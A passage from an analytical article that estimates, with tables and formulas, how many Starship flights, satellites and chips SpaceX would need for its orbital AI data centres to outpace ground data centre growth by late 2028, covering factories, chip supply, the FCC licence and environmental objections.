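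| Year | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 |
| 2027 | 33 |
| 2028 | 224 |
| 2029 | 1,500 |
| 2030 | 10,000 |

If launches follow a smooth curve through these numbers, Starship would fly about 42 times in December 2028, above that year's monthly average because the rate keeps rising. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that SpaceX stays on course for its most ambitious target. That rate would also be more than three times what current limits allow.

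Starship's flight rate could grow faster than Falcon 9's did, for two reasons. For most of its first decade, Falcon 9 depended on outside customers, who didn't have enough satellites to fill 100 flights a year. Starship already has more planned cargo than it can carry. SpaceX also had to invent booster recovery during Falcon 9's early years, and it can now apply that experience to Starship.

But 6.7-fold growth for four years running would be harder. Falcon 9 flights more than doubled in 2017, from 8 to 18, but the rocket had been reaching orbit for seven years by then. SpaceX (2026) states in its prospectus that its growth depends on launching more often and carrying more, and that both depend on "the successful development of Starship at scale".

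### Other claims on the flights

AI satellites will share Starship's flights with the three other uses listed in SpaceX's investor factsheet: Starlink V3, a second generation of satellites for mobile phones, and interplanetary travel.

Starlink has the strongest immediate claim on Starship's flights. The V3 satellites are too large for Falcon 9, and one load of 26 adds as much capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of the previous model, according to Dinner. SpaceX wants 100,000 of them, which would take about 1,670 flights at 60 satellites each, or 3,850 at the current 26. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining that number would take 333 to 770 flights a year. Even the lower figure is more than twice the annual total regulators have approved for Starship.

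SpaceX has a contract with NASA to land astronauts on the Moon from 2028, using a version of Starship that must refuel in orbit. In 2027, NASA's Artemis III mission will practise docking with an ordinary Starship. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists a test of the lunar lander in low orbit for June 2027 at the earliest.

Most of the flights are for refuelling. A ship's tanks hold about 1,600 tonnes of propellant, so a tanker that delivers 100 tonnes would have to make 16 trips to fill them, or more if some of the propellant boils away. Including the lander's own launch, each landing would take at least 17 launches. NASA also wants an uncrewed landing before it sends astronauts, so the two missions together could take 34 launches or more, which is nearly three months of flights at the approved limit. The number would fall if the lander can leave with partly filled tanks. SpaceX will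 also need test flights, because it hasn't yet transferred propellant between ships in orbit.

Missions to Mars could add to the number of launches needed in late 2028, since each ship would also need tankers. Ships can leave for Mars efficiently only about every 26 months, and a window opens around the end of that year.

SpaceX can postpone its own Mars flights and slow down Starlink, though it would lose revenue. It has less freedom to delay the Moon missions, which are scheduled for a customer. If SpaceX flew 145 times in 2028, used 34 of those flights for the Moon missions and split the rest evenly between Starlink and the Starmind AI satellites, Starmind would get about 55 flights, or fewer than five a month.

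## Satellite factories, AI chips and licences

Extra Starship flights would help only if SpaceX had satellites to put on them. SpaceX is still building its satellite factory, and each satellite needs a rack of AI chips that are also in demand for data centres on the ground. Licensing is further along. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved most of the Starmind application on 25 November 2026.

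### The Gigasat factory

SpaceX plans to build AI1 at Gigasat, a factory of 11 million square feet (about one square kilometre) in Bastrop County, east of Austin. The Real Deal's *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County* (2026) describes it as an expansion of the company's solar plant there that would be a million square feet larger than Tesla's nearby car factory. It would be more than ten times the size of Starfactory, SpaceX's largest spacecraft plant today, according to Tom's Hardware. The site will make solar cells, circuit boards, user terminals, gateways and finished satellites.

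In June 2026 Musk said the solar buildings were under construction and work on the satellite building was about to start. He expected a "reasonable volume" of satellites by the end of 2027. SpaceX is less definite on its Starmind page, which gives "as soon as late 2027" for the start of production and deployment of "thousands of AI satellites". *Тут собирают спутники Starlink* (Jin, 2026) reports that SpaceX is also spending a year enlarging its existing Starlink plant in Bastrop, which is a separate project.

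Musk's June schedule requires 556 150-kilowatt satellites a month at the end of 2027 and 5,556 a month a year later, or about one every eight minutes. The newer 250-kilowatt design reduces those rates to 333 and 3,333 a month, but each satellite is larger.

SpaceX launched its first large batch of Starlink satellites, 60 of them, in May 2019. About 10,500 were active in June 2026, an average of 124 added per month, not counting those that had already failed or come down. The rate was higher in 2025, when about three-quarters of Falcon 9's 165 launches carried Starlinks. At 24 to 29 satellites per launch, that is 250 to 300 a month. SpaceX took about six years to reach that rate.

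The target for the end of 2027 is therefore about twice Starlink's best output, and the target for the end of 2028 is about 20 times. The gap is wider when measured by solar array area. A current Starlink satellite has about 105 square metres of array, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, and AI1 has 600. Even the 2027 target would require SpaceX to produce about 12 times as much array area each month as it did for Starlink in 2025.

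Starlink's history may understate how fast SpaceX can build satellites, because the supply of Falcon 9 flights also limited how many it could use. The company calls AI1 "more streamlined" than a Starlink. Tom's Hardware finds a 2027 start credible, partly because the arrays, wiring and satellite bodies are largely conventional.

Tesla's car factory near Austin is closer to Gigasat in size and ambition. Tesla began building it in mid-2020, made the first cars there in late 2021 and reached 5,000 a week in the spring of 2023. If SpaceX started constructing the satellite building in the summer of 2026 and kept the same pace, it would make its first satellites around the end of 2027, as planned, but wouldn't reach high volume until about mid-2029. Tesla also had the advantage of already making the same car in California and China, whereas AI1 is a new design that has never flown.

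### Why chips limit both orbit and the ground

SemiAnalysis argued in June that the main shortage in AI had moved from power to chips. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) points to the advanced wafers from which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes AI processors, and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

They expect AI to use almost 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and about 86% in 2027, which leaves little more capacity to take from phones and ordinary computers. Memory supply is just as tight. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as standard memory, and AI's share of the world's memory wafers rises from 12% in 2023 to about 70% in 2027.

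Manufacturers can't expand quickly, however much money they have, because they must build a cleanroom, then install the tools, then qualify the process. Nishball and colleagues think some relief could come between 2032 and 2034. Data centre sites are easier to add. In their optimistic count, capacity outside China grows from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030, an increase of about 5 gigawatts a month.

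An orbital data centre uses the same wafers and memory as one on the ground, so moving to orbit does not ease this shortage. SemiAnalysis estimates that each gigawatt requires 354,000 wafer starts, more than 60% of them for memory. The central estimate of 4 gigawatts a month in late 2028 would therefore require about 1.4 million wafer starts a month, roughly TSMC's entire output today, although other companies would make the memory.

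### The half-of-all-chips condition

Suppose that AI chips draw the same power in orbit as on the ground. Orbit then adds more capacity in a month only if it receives more than half of the chips that go into service that month. If the power differs, the condition becomes:

**minimum share of chips for orbit** = ground power per chip ÷ (ground power per chip + orbital power per chip)

For example, if a rack can draw 140 kilowatts on the ground but only AI1's average of 120 in orbit, orbit needs 54% of the chips to match the ground's power use. If orbital IT power is instead compared with ground facility power, a PUE of 1.3 raises the ground figure to 182 kilowatts and orbit's required share to 60%.

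A chip shortage lowers the target for orbit. If companies can deploy only 4 gigawatts of chips a month between orbit and the ground, every gigawatt that SpaceX launches is one fewer on the ground, and orbit leads once it passes 2 gigawatts a month. If ground power is the tighter limit, as Musk said in October, SpaceX could launch surplus chips without slowing the ground build. But orbit would then have to exceed the full 4 gigawatts a month deployed on the ground, which would require a world supply of more than 8 gigawatts of chips a month.

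Musk expected SpaceX to install 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips a month, which amounts to 0.28 to 0.40 gigawatts. That is 14 to 20% of the 2 gigawatts being added worldwide each month, so SpaceX's present share is well below half.

Matching the 2 gigawatts now added on the ground each month would take 13,300 of the original AI1 satellites a month. At 72 chips each, they would need 960,000 chips a month, nearly five times what SpaceX is installing now. The 250-kilowatt version gives each chip more power, so 2 gigawatts would take 576,000 chips, still almost three times the current rate. If Nvidia supplied all of the 2 gigawatts added on the ground, at about 2 kilowatts a chip, it would ship about a million chips a month. Its real output for data centres is smaller, since Google, Amazon and others also design their own chips. SpaceX would therefore need most of what Nvidia makes today, and Nvidia's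 other customers would have to accept fewer chips or find them elsewhere.

Nvidia will presumably make more chips by late 2028, but its other customers are expanding too. Even if SpaceX put every chip it is likely to have into orbit, it would probably add less than half of 4 gigawatts a month. The central projection for 2028 has SpaceX adding 0.67 gigawatts a month on the ground, and the June schedule adds 0.83 in orbit. The total of 1.5 gigawatts a month is about four to five times SpaceX's current rate, but only 38% of 4 gigawatts.

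The narrow reading of Musk's forecast counts only SpaceX's own ground additions, so it requires the company to launch more than half of its new chips. The same two figures would put that share at 55%. SpaceX can choose how to divide its chips between ground and orbit, but it doesn't control the supply.

SpaceX would need a reason to choose orbit, though. The 20 gigawatts of power and cooling it plans to add on the ground in 2027 could support about 15 gigawatts of computing at a PUE of 1.3, leaving room for 5 gigawatts more chips than it expects to install. While that room exists, SpaceX can put scarce chips to use in Memphis without waiting for satellites and rockets, and it can repair them there. On the ground, 3 to 6% of AI chips a year fail in ways that need a technician, according to Nishball and colleagues. At that rate, a satellite with 72 chips would lose two to four a year. These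 losses hardly affect Musk's comparison of new capacity, but they would reduce the installed total in orbit over time.

### Nvidia's space version of Vera Rubin

The first Starmind satellites will carry the compact space version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026) quotes Musk describing it as "significantly simpler, lower cost, denser and lighter than a traditional rack". A lighter rack helps with launches but doesn't reduce the number of Rubin chips needed, so it doesn't change the competition with ground customers for those chips.

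SpaceX says its satellites can take computing modules from any supplier. SemiAnalysis thinks smaller, specialized chips like the ones in Tesla's cars are more likely to be used in orbit eventually. Chips that used ordinary memory instead of HBM would need fewer memory wafers, and SpaceX wouldn't have to outbid Nvidia's other customers for the chips. But a chip factory would still have to make the processors, and the most advanced ones are nearly full.

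### Terafab

Musk's answer to the chip shortage is Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas. When he launched the project in March 2026, he said it would make a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing a year, about 80% of it for space. Output would grow to a million wafers a month from an initial 100,000, which had a budget of $20 to $25 billion. The first wafers were due in 2027 and mass production in 2028.

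At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 354,000 wafers per gigawatt, the opening rate would support 0.28 gigawatts a month, of which orbit would get about 0.23. That would be useful to SpaceX, but it is about a ninth of the 2 gigawatts orbit needs if chips are the limit. A million wafers a month would support 2.8 gigawatts a month, or 34 gigawatts a year, which is a thirtieth of the terawatt Musk described.

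Terafab is unlikely to contribute even the smaller amount by late 2028. In August, *Teksas staje się sercem kosmicznej AI?* (Wojciechowska, 2026) placed the project in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. In October, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still called it a proposed facility. TSMC, which has decades of experience, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. An advanced wafer also spends several months in the factory before packaging and testing, so chips for satellites launched in December 2028 would have to enter production by about mid-2028.

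Terafab's owners don't have a manufacturing process either. Nishball and colleagues expect Terafab would have to license one. They think making HBM from scratch would be even harder, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron hold the know-how and thousands of patents. In the SemiAnalysis scenario most favourable to Musk, Terafab adds a million wafers a month by 2040.

### The FCC licence

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 and had a decision in just under ten months. The order is "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", with conditions, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). It covers up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, though SpaceX had asked for altitudes up to 2,000 kilometres. The approved range includes the 600 to 800 kilometres where Musk expects AI1 to fly, but excludes the eclipse-free orbits above 1,400 kilometres.

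The satellites will communicate mainly by laser. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that they may use radio only for backup and emergency control, and that SpaceX must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference until it fixes the problem. The company must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. These deadlines all fall years after 2028, so they do not require SpaceX to meet Musk's schedule.

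The limit of a million satellites won't matter in 2028 either. If SpaceX followed the June schedule with steady monthly growth, it would launch about 29,000 satellites that year, 3% of the limit. The limit could matter soon afterwards. If each satellite works for five years, a fleet of a million needs 16,700 replacements a month, which is 2.5 gigawatts a month at 150 kilowatts each. SpaceX could launch faster than that while filling the constellation, but 4 gigawatts a month would fill it in a little over three years. After that, SpaceX would need more powerful satellites or a larger licence to stay ahead of terrestrial compute.

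The FCC postponed its decision on how SpaceX may dispose of some old satellites. The company wants to move those above 600 kilometres into graveyard orbits instead of burning them up in the atmosphere, according to AiSeek's *FCC authorizes up to 1 million SpaceX Starmind satellites* (2026). If the FCC refuses, those satellites would have to carry some extra propellant for the descent. A refusal needn't delay the first launches, since a satellite launched in 2028 should work until about 2033.

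### Collisions, astronomy and re-entry

Amazon's satellite business, its rival Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

**Collisions** are the risk most likely to interrupt launches. Many satellites in dawn-dusk orbits would share a narrow band around the Earth that other companies also want to use. Nishball and colleagues cite estimates that low Earth orbit as a whole has room for between 100,000 and more than a million satellites, with much less room in the dawn-dusk part. The 29,000 AI1s of the June schedule would have about 17 square kilometres of solar array between them, some 16 times as much as all the Starlinks active in June 2026. Most debris would only make a small hole in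 an array and disable a few cells, but a larger piece could break up a satellite and spread fragments along an orbit full of others. Such an accident in 2028 could lead regulators, or SpaceX itself, to stop launches for months.

**Astronomy.** The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* estimates that arrays 4 kilometres across would outshine Venus. AI1's array is far smaller, but the paper's method, which scales brightness with array area, gives a rough figure for it. AI1 has nearly six times the array area of a current Starlink, which would make it about two magnitudes brighter, or somewhat less after allowing for its higher orbit. Many AI1s would then be visible to the naked eye in a dark sky, especially for about an hour and a half after sunset and before sunrise. SpaceX might have to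 fit shades or darker coatings, which would add some mass and testing time. Without a regulator willing to require them, astronomers have little power to slow the programme before 2028.

**Re-entry pollution** would take longest to appear. Satellites burning up leave metal particles in the upper atmosphere, and scientists are still studying how these affect the ozone layer and the climate. If SpaceX replaced a million satellites of 2.14 tonnes every five years, about 430,000 tonnes would burn up each year. The usual estimate for natural meteoroids is around 16,000 tonnes a year. Almost none of the satellite burn-up would happen before 2033, but opponents can already cite it in court. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the environmental law group Earthjustice has accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental impact.

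A lawsuit probably wouldn't stop the first launches. The International Dark-Sky Association challenged the FCC's December 2022 licence for second-generation Starlink satellites on environmental grounds. SpaceX kept launching during the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the licence in July 2024, 19 months after the FCC granted it. The same interval would put a ruling on Starmind in about June 2028. A ruling against SpaceX would come just as the company was trying to increase production, and a new environmental review could take the rest of the year. Starship's launch sites need their own approvals, which currently allow about 145 flights a year.

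### From prototype to volume production

SpaceX's published dates leave very little time between the first satellite and mass production:

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Ground tests of complete satellites | Needed for the launch date below |
| October to December 2027 | First AI1 launch, first Gigasat output | Musk and SpaceX |
| End of 2027 | 556 satellites a month | June schedule |
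| During 2028 | Larger deployment | Musk |
| End of 2028 | 5,556 satellites a month | June schedule |

On these dates, SpaceX would reach twice Starlink's best output within three months of the first launch. Channel Insider notes that the company hasn't said how many satellites that launch will carry. If it carries one or two, they will effectively be prototypes. SpaceX launched two Starlink test satellites in February 2018 and the first batch of 60 redesigned satellites in May 2019. The same 15-month gap would put the first large batch of AI1s in early 2029.

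SpaceX can probably move faster this time because it has far more experience and can test the solar cells and lasers on Starlink V3 before AI1 flies. But AI1's large radiator and liquid-cooled rack have to work in orbit, and a fault in either could force changes to a production line already under construction. Waiting for test results before buying tools would delay volume production, while building thousands of satellites before then would risk launching them all with the same fault.

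On a fast but believable schedule, SpaceX would have a few AI1 satellites in orbit around the end of 2027. The first production batches would follow in mid-2028, and the rate would reach 300 to 600 satellites a month by December 2028. At 150 kilowatts per satellite, SpaceX would then add 0.05 to 0.09 gigawatts a month in orbit, at most about an eighth of its own expected additions on the ground.

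## Satellites, tonnes and launches per month for orbit to pull ahead

Based on SpaceX's published figures for AI1 and Starship, putting 1 gigawatt of computing into orbit every month would take 143 Starship flights a month. At the same number of flights per gigawatt, overtaking the company's own ground additions in late 2028 would take about 100 flights a month, and overtaking all the world's AI data centres would take about 570.

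### One gigawatt a month

The base calculation uses AI1's average power of 120 kilowatts, SpaceX's specific power of 70 kilowatts per ton and Starship's advertised payload of 100 tonnes:

- **satellites** = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 120 kW = 8,333
- **tonnes** = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 70 kW per tonne = 14,286
- **flights** = 14,286 t ÷ 100 t = 143 a month, or 4.8 a day in a 30-day month

A flight that carries 100 tonnes at 70 kilowatts per tonne delivers 7 megawatts, so dividing any monthly target in megawatts by 7 gives the number of flights needed.

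These estimates are generous to SpaceX. They treat 70 kilowatts per ton as average power, which makes each satellite weigh only 1.7 tonnes. They assume that Starship can carry its full 100 tonnes to a near-polar orbit, though about 50 is more likely. They also assume that 58 satellites fit in each rocket, though the limit may be 30.

Even so, the tonnage is far more than the world launches today. Musk told investors in August that Falcon delivers roughly 2,500 tons to orbit a year and the rest of the world about 300, according to SpaceX's transcript of the call. At that rate, the world would need five years to launch one gigawatt of AI1 satellites, even if it launched nothing else.

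### The three thresholds

To match the central estimates of ground additions in late 2028, SpaceX would have to launch this much every month:

| Ground additions to match | Satellites | Tonnes | Flights a month | Flights a day | Flights a month, low to high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's own, 0.7 GW | 5,833 | 10,000 | 100 | 3.3 | 57 to 114 |
| AI data centres worldwide, 4 GW | 33,333 | 57,143 | 571 | 19.0 | 286 to 1,000 |
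| All data centres worldwide, 4.5 GW | 37,500 | 64,286 | 643 | 21.4 | 357 to 1,071 |

The low and high cases come from the projections of ground additions, with the satellite and the rocket unchanged.

For comparison, SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcons a month in 2025, according to van Berkel. In *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*, Wall (2026) reports that Musk forecast on the August call that Starship would probably be flying at least daily in about a year. Thirty flights a month would carry 0.21 gigawatts if they all carried AI satellites. That is less than a third of SpaceX's expected ground additions and about a twentieth of the worldwide figure for AI.

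Musk usually responds to large flight numbers by pointing out that airlines make far more flights, over 100,000 a day according to Fortune, but airlines have thousands of airports. Starship has one working launch pad and firm plans for four more in Texas and Florida. If each pad launched twice a day into the dawn-dusk orbit, the five could manage at most 300 flights a month, carrying 2.1 gigawatts. Starship is unlikely to fly often enough in 2028 to reach this limit, but matching the worldwide AI figure would take at least ten pads.

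If a chip shortage held total additions to 4 gigawatts a month, orbit would pull ahead by adding just over 2 gigawatts a month, which would take 286 flights. Five pads working at their limit every day could barely manage that many.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row here changes a single input and keeps the rest of the base case, still for 1 gigawatt a month:

| Change | Satellites | Tonnes | Flights a month | Flights a day |
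|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (120 kW, 70 kW per tonne, 100 t) | 8,333 | 14,286 | 143 | 4.8 |
| 150 kW per satellite | 6,667 | 14,286 | 143 | 4.8 |
| 40 kW per tonne | 8,333 | 25,000 | 250 | 8.3 |
| 100 kW per tonne | 8,333 | 10,000 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 50 tonnes per flight | 8,333 | 14,286 | 286 | 9.5 |
| 150 tonnes per flight | 8,333 | 14,286 | 95 | 3.2 |
| No more than 26 satellites per flight | 8,333 | 14,286 | 321 | 10.7 |

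Payload per flight matters most to the number of flights. Cutting it from 150 tonnes to 50 triples the number, while cutting power from 100 kilowatts per tonne to 40 multiplies it by 2.5. The same proportional change in either input has the same effect, so payload matters more only because its plausible range is wider.

As long as power per ton stays the same, changing the power of each satellite changes the number of satellites but not the number of flights. But if SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton refers to peak power, the satellites in the base case weigh 17,900 tonnes in total and need 179 flights instead of 143.

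Starship carried 26 Starlink V3s on each of its two orbital flights, so a limit of 26 satellites is cautious but plausible for the bulkier AI1. ABI Research's *SpaceX Just Solved Starmind and the Space Industry’s Biggest Bottleneck* puts the load at 30 to 50 AI1 satellites, or 4 to 6 megawatts of sustained computing per launch. At that load, a gigawatt would take 167 to 250 flights, which is more than the base case even at the top of ABI's range.

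When the rocket runs out of room before it reaches its weight limit, a different formula applies:

**flights** = capacity ÷ (satellites per flight × power per satellite)

When volume limits how many satellites fit on a flight, making them lighter doesn't save any flights unless they also fold up smaller. The number of flights then depends heavily on the power of each satellite. With 26 satellites on board, counting each at its 150-kilowatt peak instead of its 120-kilowatt average cuts the flights per gigawatt from 321 to 256. The number of flights needed is the larger of the results from the mass and volume formulas.

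Combining inputs gives a much wider spread. The favourable case counts peak power and uses the table's best values for mass and payload, while the unfavourable case counts average power and uses the worst values. The planning case uses 50 kilowatts per tonne and 50 tonnes per flight, the safer figures for AI1 after power losses and for Starship's payload to a near-polar orbit.

| Case | Specific power | Payload | Delivered per flight | Flights per GW | To match SpaceX's own | To match AI worldwide | To match all worldwide |
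|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 100 kW/t | 150 t | 15 MW | 67 | 47 | 267 | 300 |
| Base | 70 kW/t | 100 t | 7 MW | 143 | 100 | 571 | 643 |
| Planning | 50 kW/t | 50 t | 2.5 MW | 400 | 280 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Unfavourable | 40 kW/t | 50 t | 2 MW | 500 | 350 | 2,000 | 2,250 |

The favourable case would need 100 satellites on each flight, more than the 80 that might fit in the current Starship. Even then, matching AI data centres worldwide would take 267 flights a month, over 100 more than SpaceX launched in all of 2025. Van Berkel is more optimistic, estimating about 50 Starship launches per gigawatt. At his 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, each flight would have to carry 200 tonnes, twice what SpaceX advertises for the version now flying. With 50 launches per gigawatt, matching AI data centres worldwide would take 200 flights a month.

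The planning case, the most realistic of the four, needs nearly three times as many flights as the base case. Under the planning assumptions, five pads each launching twice a day could put only 0.75 gigawatts a month into orbit, just enough to pass SpaceX's own ground additions.

The number of flights needed depends more on the choice of threshold than on any single property of the satellite or rocket. Counting all the world's AI data centres instead of only SpaceX's multiplies the number of flights by 5.7.

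### Does the June schedule fit the forecast?

Under Musk's June schedule, SpaceX would be launching at a rate of 10 gigawatts a year by the end of 2028, or 0.83 gigawatts a month. With the base inputs, that requires 6,944 satellites a month, with a total mass of 11,905 tonnes, on 119 flights, or about four a day. The planning case requires 333 flights a month.

Musk was less sure of reaching 10 gigawatts a year than of reaching 1. In the interview that Tom's Hardware quotes, he said SpaceX "probably can" reach 1 gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, then described the tenfold growth after that as something the company would do "aspirationally". The October post relies on that 10-gigawatt rate or a higher one.

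Here is the scheduled orbital rate as a share of each estimate of ground additions in late 2028:

| Ground additions | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's own | 208% | 119% | 104% |
| AI data centres worldwide | 42% | 21% | 12% |
| All data centres worldwide | 33% | 19% | 11% |

The schedule matches Musk's forecast only if "terrestrial" means SpaceX's own data centres, but then it matches closely. If launches grow steadily from the rate scheduled for the end of 2027 to the rate scheduled for the end of 2028, the orbital rate passes 0.7 gigawatts a month around the start of December 2028, almost exactly when Musk said it would.

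The October forecast for 2029 also fits the narrow reading better. Musk expected orbit to be far ahead that year and, according to 东方财富网, added that ground computing is negligible next to orbital computing. The June schedule reaches 8.3 gigawatts a month at the end of 2029. That would be more than ten times SpaceX's own ground additions if they stayed near 0.7 or 0.8 gigawatts a month, but only 1.6 times the worldwide AI figure, which reaches 5.3 by then in the central case. Few people would call ground computing negligible at that second ratio.

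None of this proves which reading Musk had in mind. He may have been thinking of the whole world and simply been more optimistic in October than in June. On the June schedule, orbit overtakes AI data centres worldwide in about October 2029:

**months after December 2028** = 12 × log(4 ÷ 0.83) ÷ log(10 ÷ 1.32) = 9.3

The 10 is the yearly growth in orbit, and the 1.32 is the central estimate of yearly growth on the ground. If SpaceX kept to a schedule that looks far too fast, the wide reading would be wrong by less than a year.

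The margin on the narrow reading is thin, and SpaceX's plans for building on the ground have been shrinking it. In August, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Musk's "conservative" aim was to add 6 to 8 gigawatts on the ground in 2027. If that pace continued through 2028, it would add 0.5 to 0.67 gigawatts a month, and the scheduled orbital rate would be at least 25% higher. By October the plan for 2027 had grown to about 10 gigawatts, the same rate as the orbital target.

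The delay between launch and service could also remove the margin. If satellites took three months to enter service, 0.47 gigawatts of orbital capacity would do so in December 2028. That exceeds the low case for SpaceX's ground additions but not the central one. Measured by capacity in service, the crossover would come around the beginning of March 2029.

Regulators have approved about 12 Starship launches a month, which would carry 0.084 gigawatts on the base inputs. That equals the scheduled monthly rate for the end of 2027, but would leave no flights for Starlink or NASA. The scheduled rate for the end of 2028 is ten times higher, so current permits would not cover it.

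### How fast flights and satellites would have to grow

The growth needed to reach a monthly target is:

**monthly growth** = (target ÷ starting rate)^(1 ÷ months) − 1

**doubling time** = months × log 2 ÷ log(target ÷ starting rate)

A fair starting rate for flights is one in December 2026, since Starship's next launch is due on 16 December, which would be 33 days after the previous one. That leaves 24 months until December 2028. Starting from the 2026 average of five flights a year gives slightly lower growth rates because the period is longer.

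Growth in satellites is harder to calculate because SpaceX has no AI satellites in orbit, and a percentage growth rate needs a starting number above zero. The figures here therefore assume a first batch of 26 in December 2027, at the end of the quarter Musk gave for the first launch, which leaves 12 months until December 2028.

| To match in December 2028 | Flights that month | Growth in flights per month | Doubling time | Growth in satellites per month | Doubling time |
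|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's own ground additions | 100 | 21% | 3.6 months | 57% | 1.5 months |
| Musk's June schedule | 119 | 22% | 3.5 months | 59% | 1.5 months |
| AI data centres worldwide | 571 | 30% | 2.6 months | 82% | 1.2 months |
| All data centres worldwide | 643 | 31% | 2.6 months | 83% | 1.1 months |

Matching the world's AI data centres takes nearly six times as many flights as matching SpaceX's own, but growth this fast makes up that difference in about seven months. The narrow reading is easier, but it still needs growth that no large rocket has achieved.

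Falcon 9 flights rose from 60 in 2022 to 91 in 2023, or 3.5% a month, a rate that doubles flights in about 20 months. In 2017, the rocket's best early year, flights rose from 8 to 18, or 7% a month. Growth has since slowed. SpaceX made 78 launches in the first half of 2026, a little below the 2025 pace, although it said in August that Falcon was then flying more often than ever.

Musk's goal of 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030 implies growth of 17% a month, which is also too slow. At that rate, Starship would fly about 42 times in December 2028, but it would take 100 flights to match SpaceX's own ground additions. The 42 flights would carry 0.29 gigawatts on the base inputs. In the favourable case they would carry 0.63 gigawatts, which is between the low and central estimates of SpaceX's ground additions. The narrow reading could therefore come true at that growth rate if nearly everything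 about the satellite and the rocket went well, and if Starship carried almost nothing but these satellites.

To reach a flight a day by August 2027, SpaceX would have to increase its flights by 53% a month from now until then. After that, reaching 100 a month by December 2028 would take growth of only 8% a month, close to Falcon 9's growth rate in 2017. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the next eight months, and the flight count in the summer of 2027 will be good evidence of whether the narrow reading is still possible.

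Measuring tonnes instead of flights gives a fairer starting point than one flight a month, because Starship has only just begun carrying satellites and SpaceX already launches a lot of cargo on Falcon. SpaceX put 1,041 tons into orbit in the first half of 2026, or about 174 a month. That monthly total would have to double every five and a half months to reach 10,000 tonnes by December 2028, or about every four months to reach 57,143. These growth rates are slower than those calculated from one Starship flight a month, but Falcon can't carry AI1, so Starship would have to supply nearly all of the increase.

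The FAA limits flights per year, so the annual total matters as well as the monthly rate. Building up to 100 Starship flights in December 2028 would mean about 515 flights that year, three and a half times the current limit, and building up to 571 would mean about 2,350.

The satellite figures rise most steeply, and the growth they require depends heavily on the date of the first launch. If the first 26 satellites flew in March 2028 instead of December 2027, matching SpaceX's own ground additions by the end of the year would take growth of 82% a month, as steep as matching worldwide additions would be with a December launch. A larger first batch would lower the required growth rate, but SpaceX would have to build hundreds of satellites before any had worked in orbit. AI1 would have to go from 26 satellites to 5,833 a month in one year, whereas Starlink took about six years to go from a first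 batch of 60 to 250 or 300 a month.

### Morningstar's 6,667 flights a year

R&D World reports that Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that SpaceX's long-term goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year would require about 6,667 Starship flights a year and some 530 times current global launch mass. The same formulas can be used to check this estimate.

The flight count follows from Musk's 2025 target of a million tons a year, at 100 kilowatts per ton, and a payload of 150 tonnes per flight. The arithmetic is sound, but both inputs are better than anything SpaceX now publishes for AI1 and the current Starship. Updating them raises the count:

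| Specific power | Payload per flight | Flights a year for 100 GW | Flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW/t | 150 t | 6,667 | 18 |
| 100 kW/t | 100 t | 10,000 | 27 |
| 70 kW/t | 100 t | 14,286 | 39 |
| 50 kW/t | 50 t | 40,000 | 110 |

The second row uses the figure of 10,000 launches, which Dwarkesh Patel put to Musk in February and Musk accepted. In the same interview, Musk said SpaceX would build enough Starships for perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 launches a year, according to Fortune. That would be enough for the third row but not the fourth.

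Morningstar's comparison with global launch mass is harder to reproduce. If a million tonnes is 530 times what the world launches in a year, the world launches about 1,900 tonnes, which is less than Musk says Falcon alone delivers. With his figures for Falcon and the rest of the world, the multiple is about 360. Morningstar may have used an earlier year, when the world launched less.

Launching 100 gigawatts a year means 8.3 a month, about twice the central estimate of what AI data centres worldwide will add each month in late 2028. Van Berkel notes that projected worldwide additions in 2030 for AI training and for running finished models are each well below 100 gigawatts. At 100 gigawatts a year, orbit would probably lead however "terrestrial" is defined.

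Morningstar called the 6,667 flights "well beyond any near-term planning horizon". On SpaceX's current figures, matching the world's AI data centres in December 2028 takes 571 flights a month, or about 6,860 a year. For the wide reading of Musk's forecast to come true, Starship would therefore have to slightly exceed Morningstar's figure within two years.

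## What outside analysts estimate, and how cost affects the pace

Musk's forecast is about quantity, but cost affects how much computing gets launched. SpaceX can launch a few hundred satellites at a loss to test them. But overtaking even its own ground additions would take about 0.7 gigawatts a month, and every published estimate puts the cost of a gigawatt of orbital computing in the tens of billions of dollars or more. Whoever funds this each month could instead put the same chips in a building in Memphis, and will choose orbit only if it is cheaper, or if there is no room on the ground and customers will pay extra.

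### How much orbit can save

Chips cost about the same wherever they run, so moving to orbit can reduce only the other costs. R&D World reports that Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Musk in February, pointing out that energy is only 10 to 15% of a data centre's total cost.

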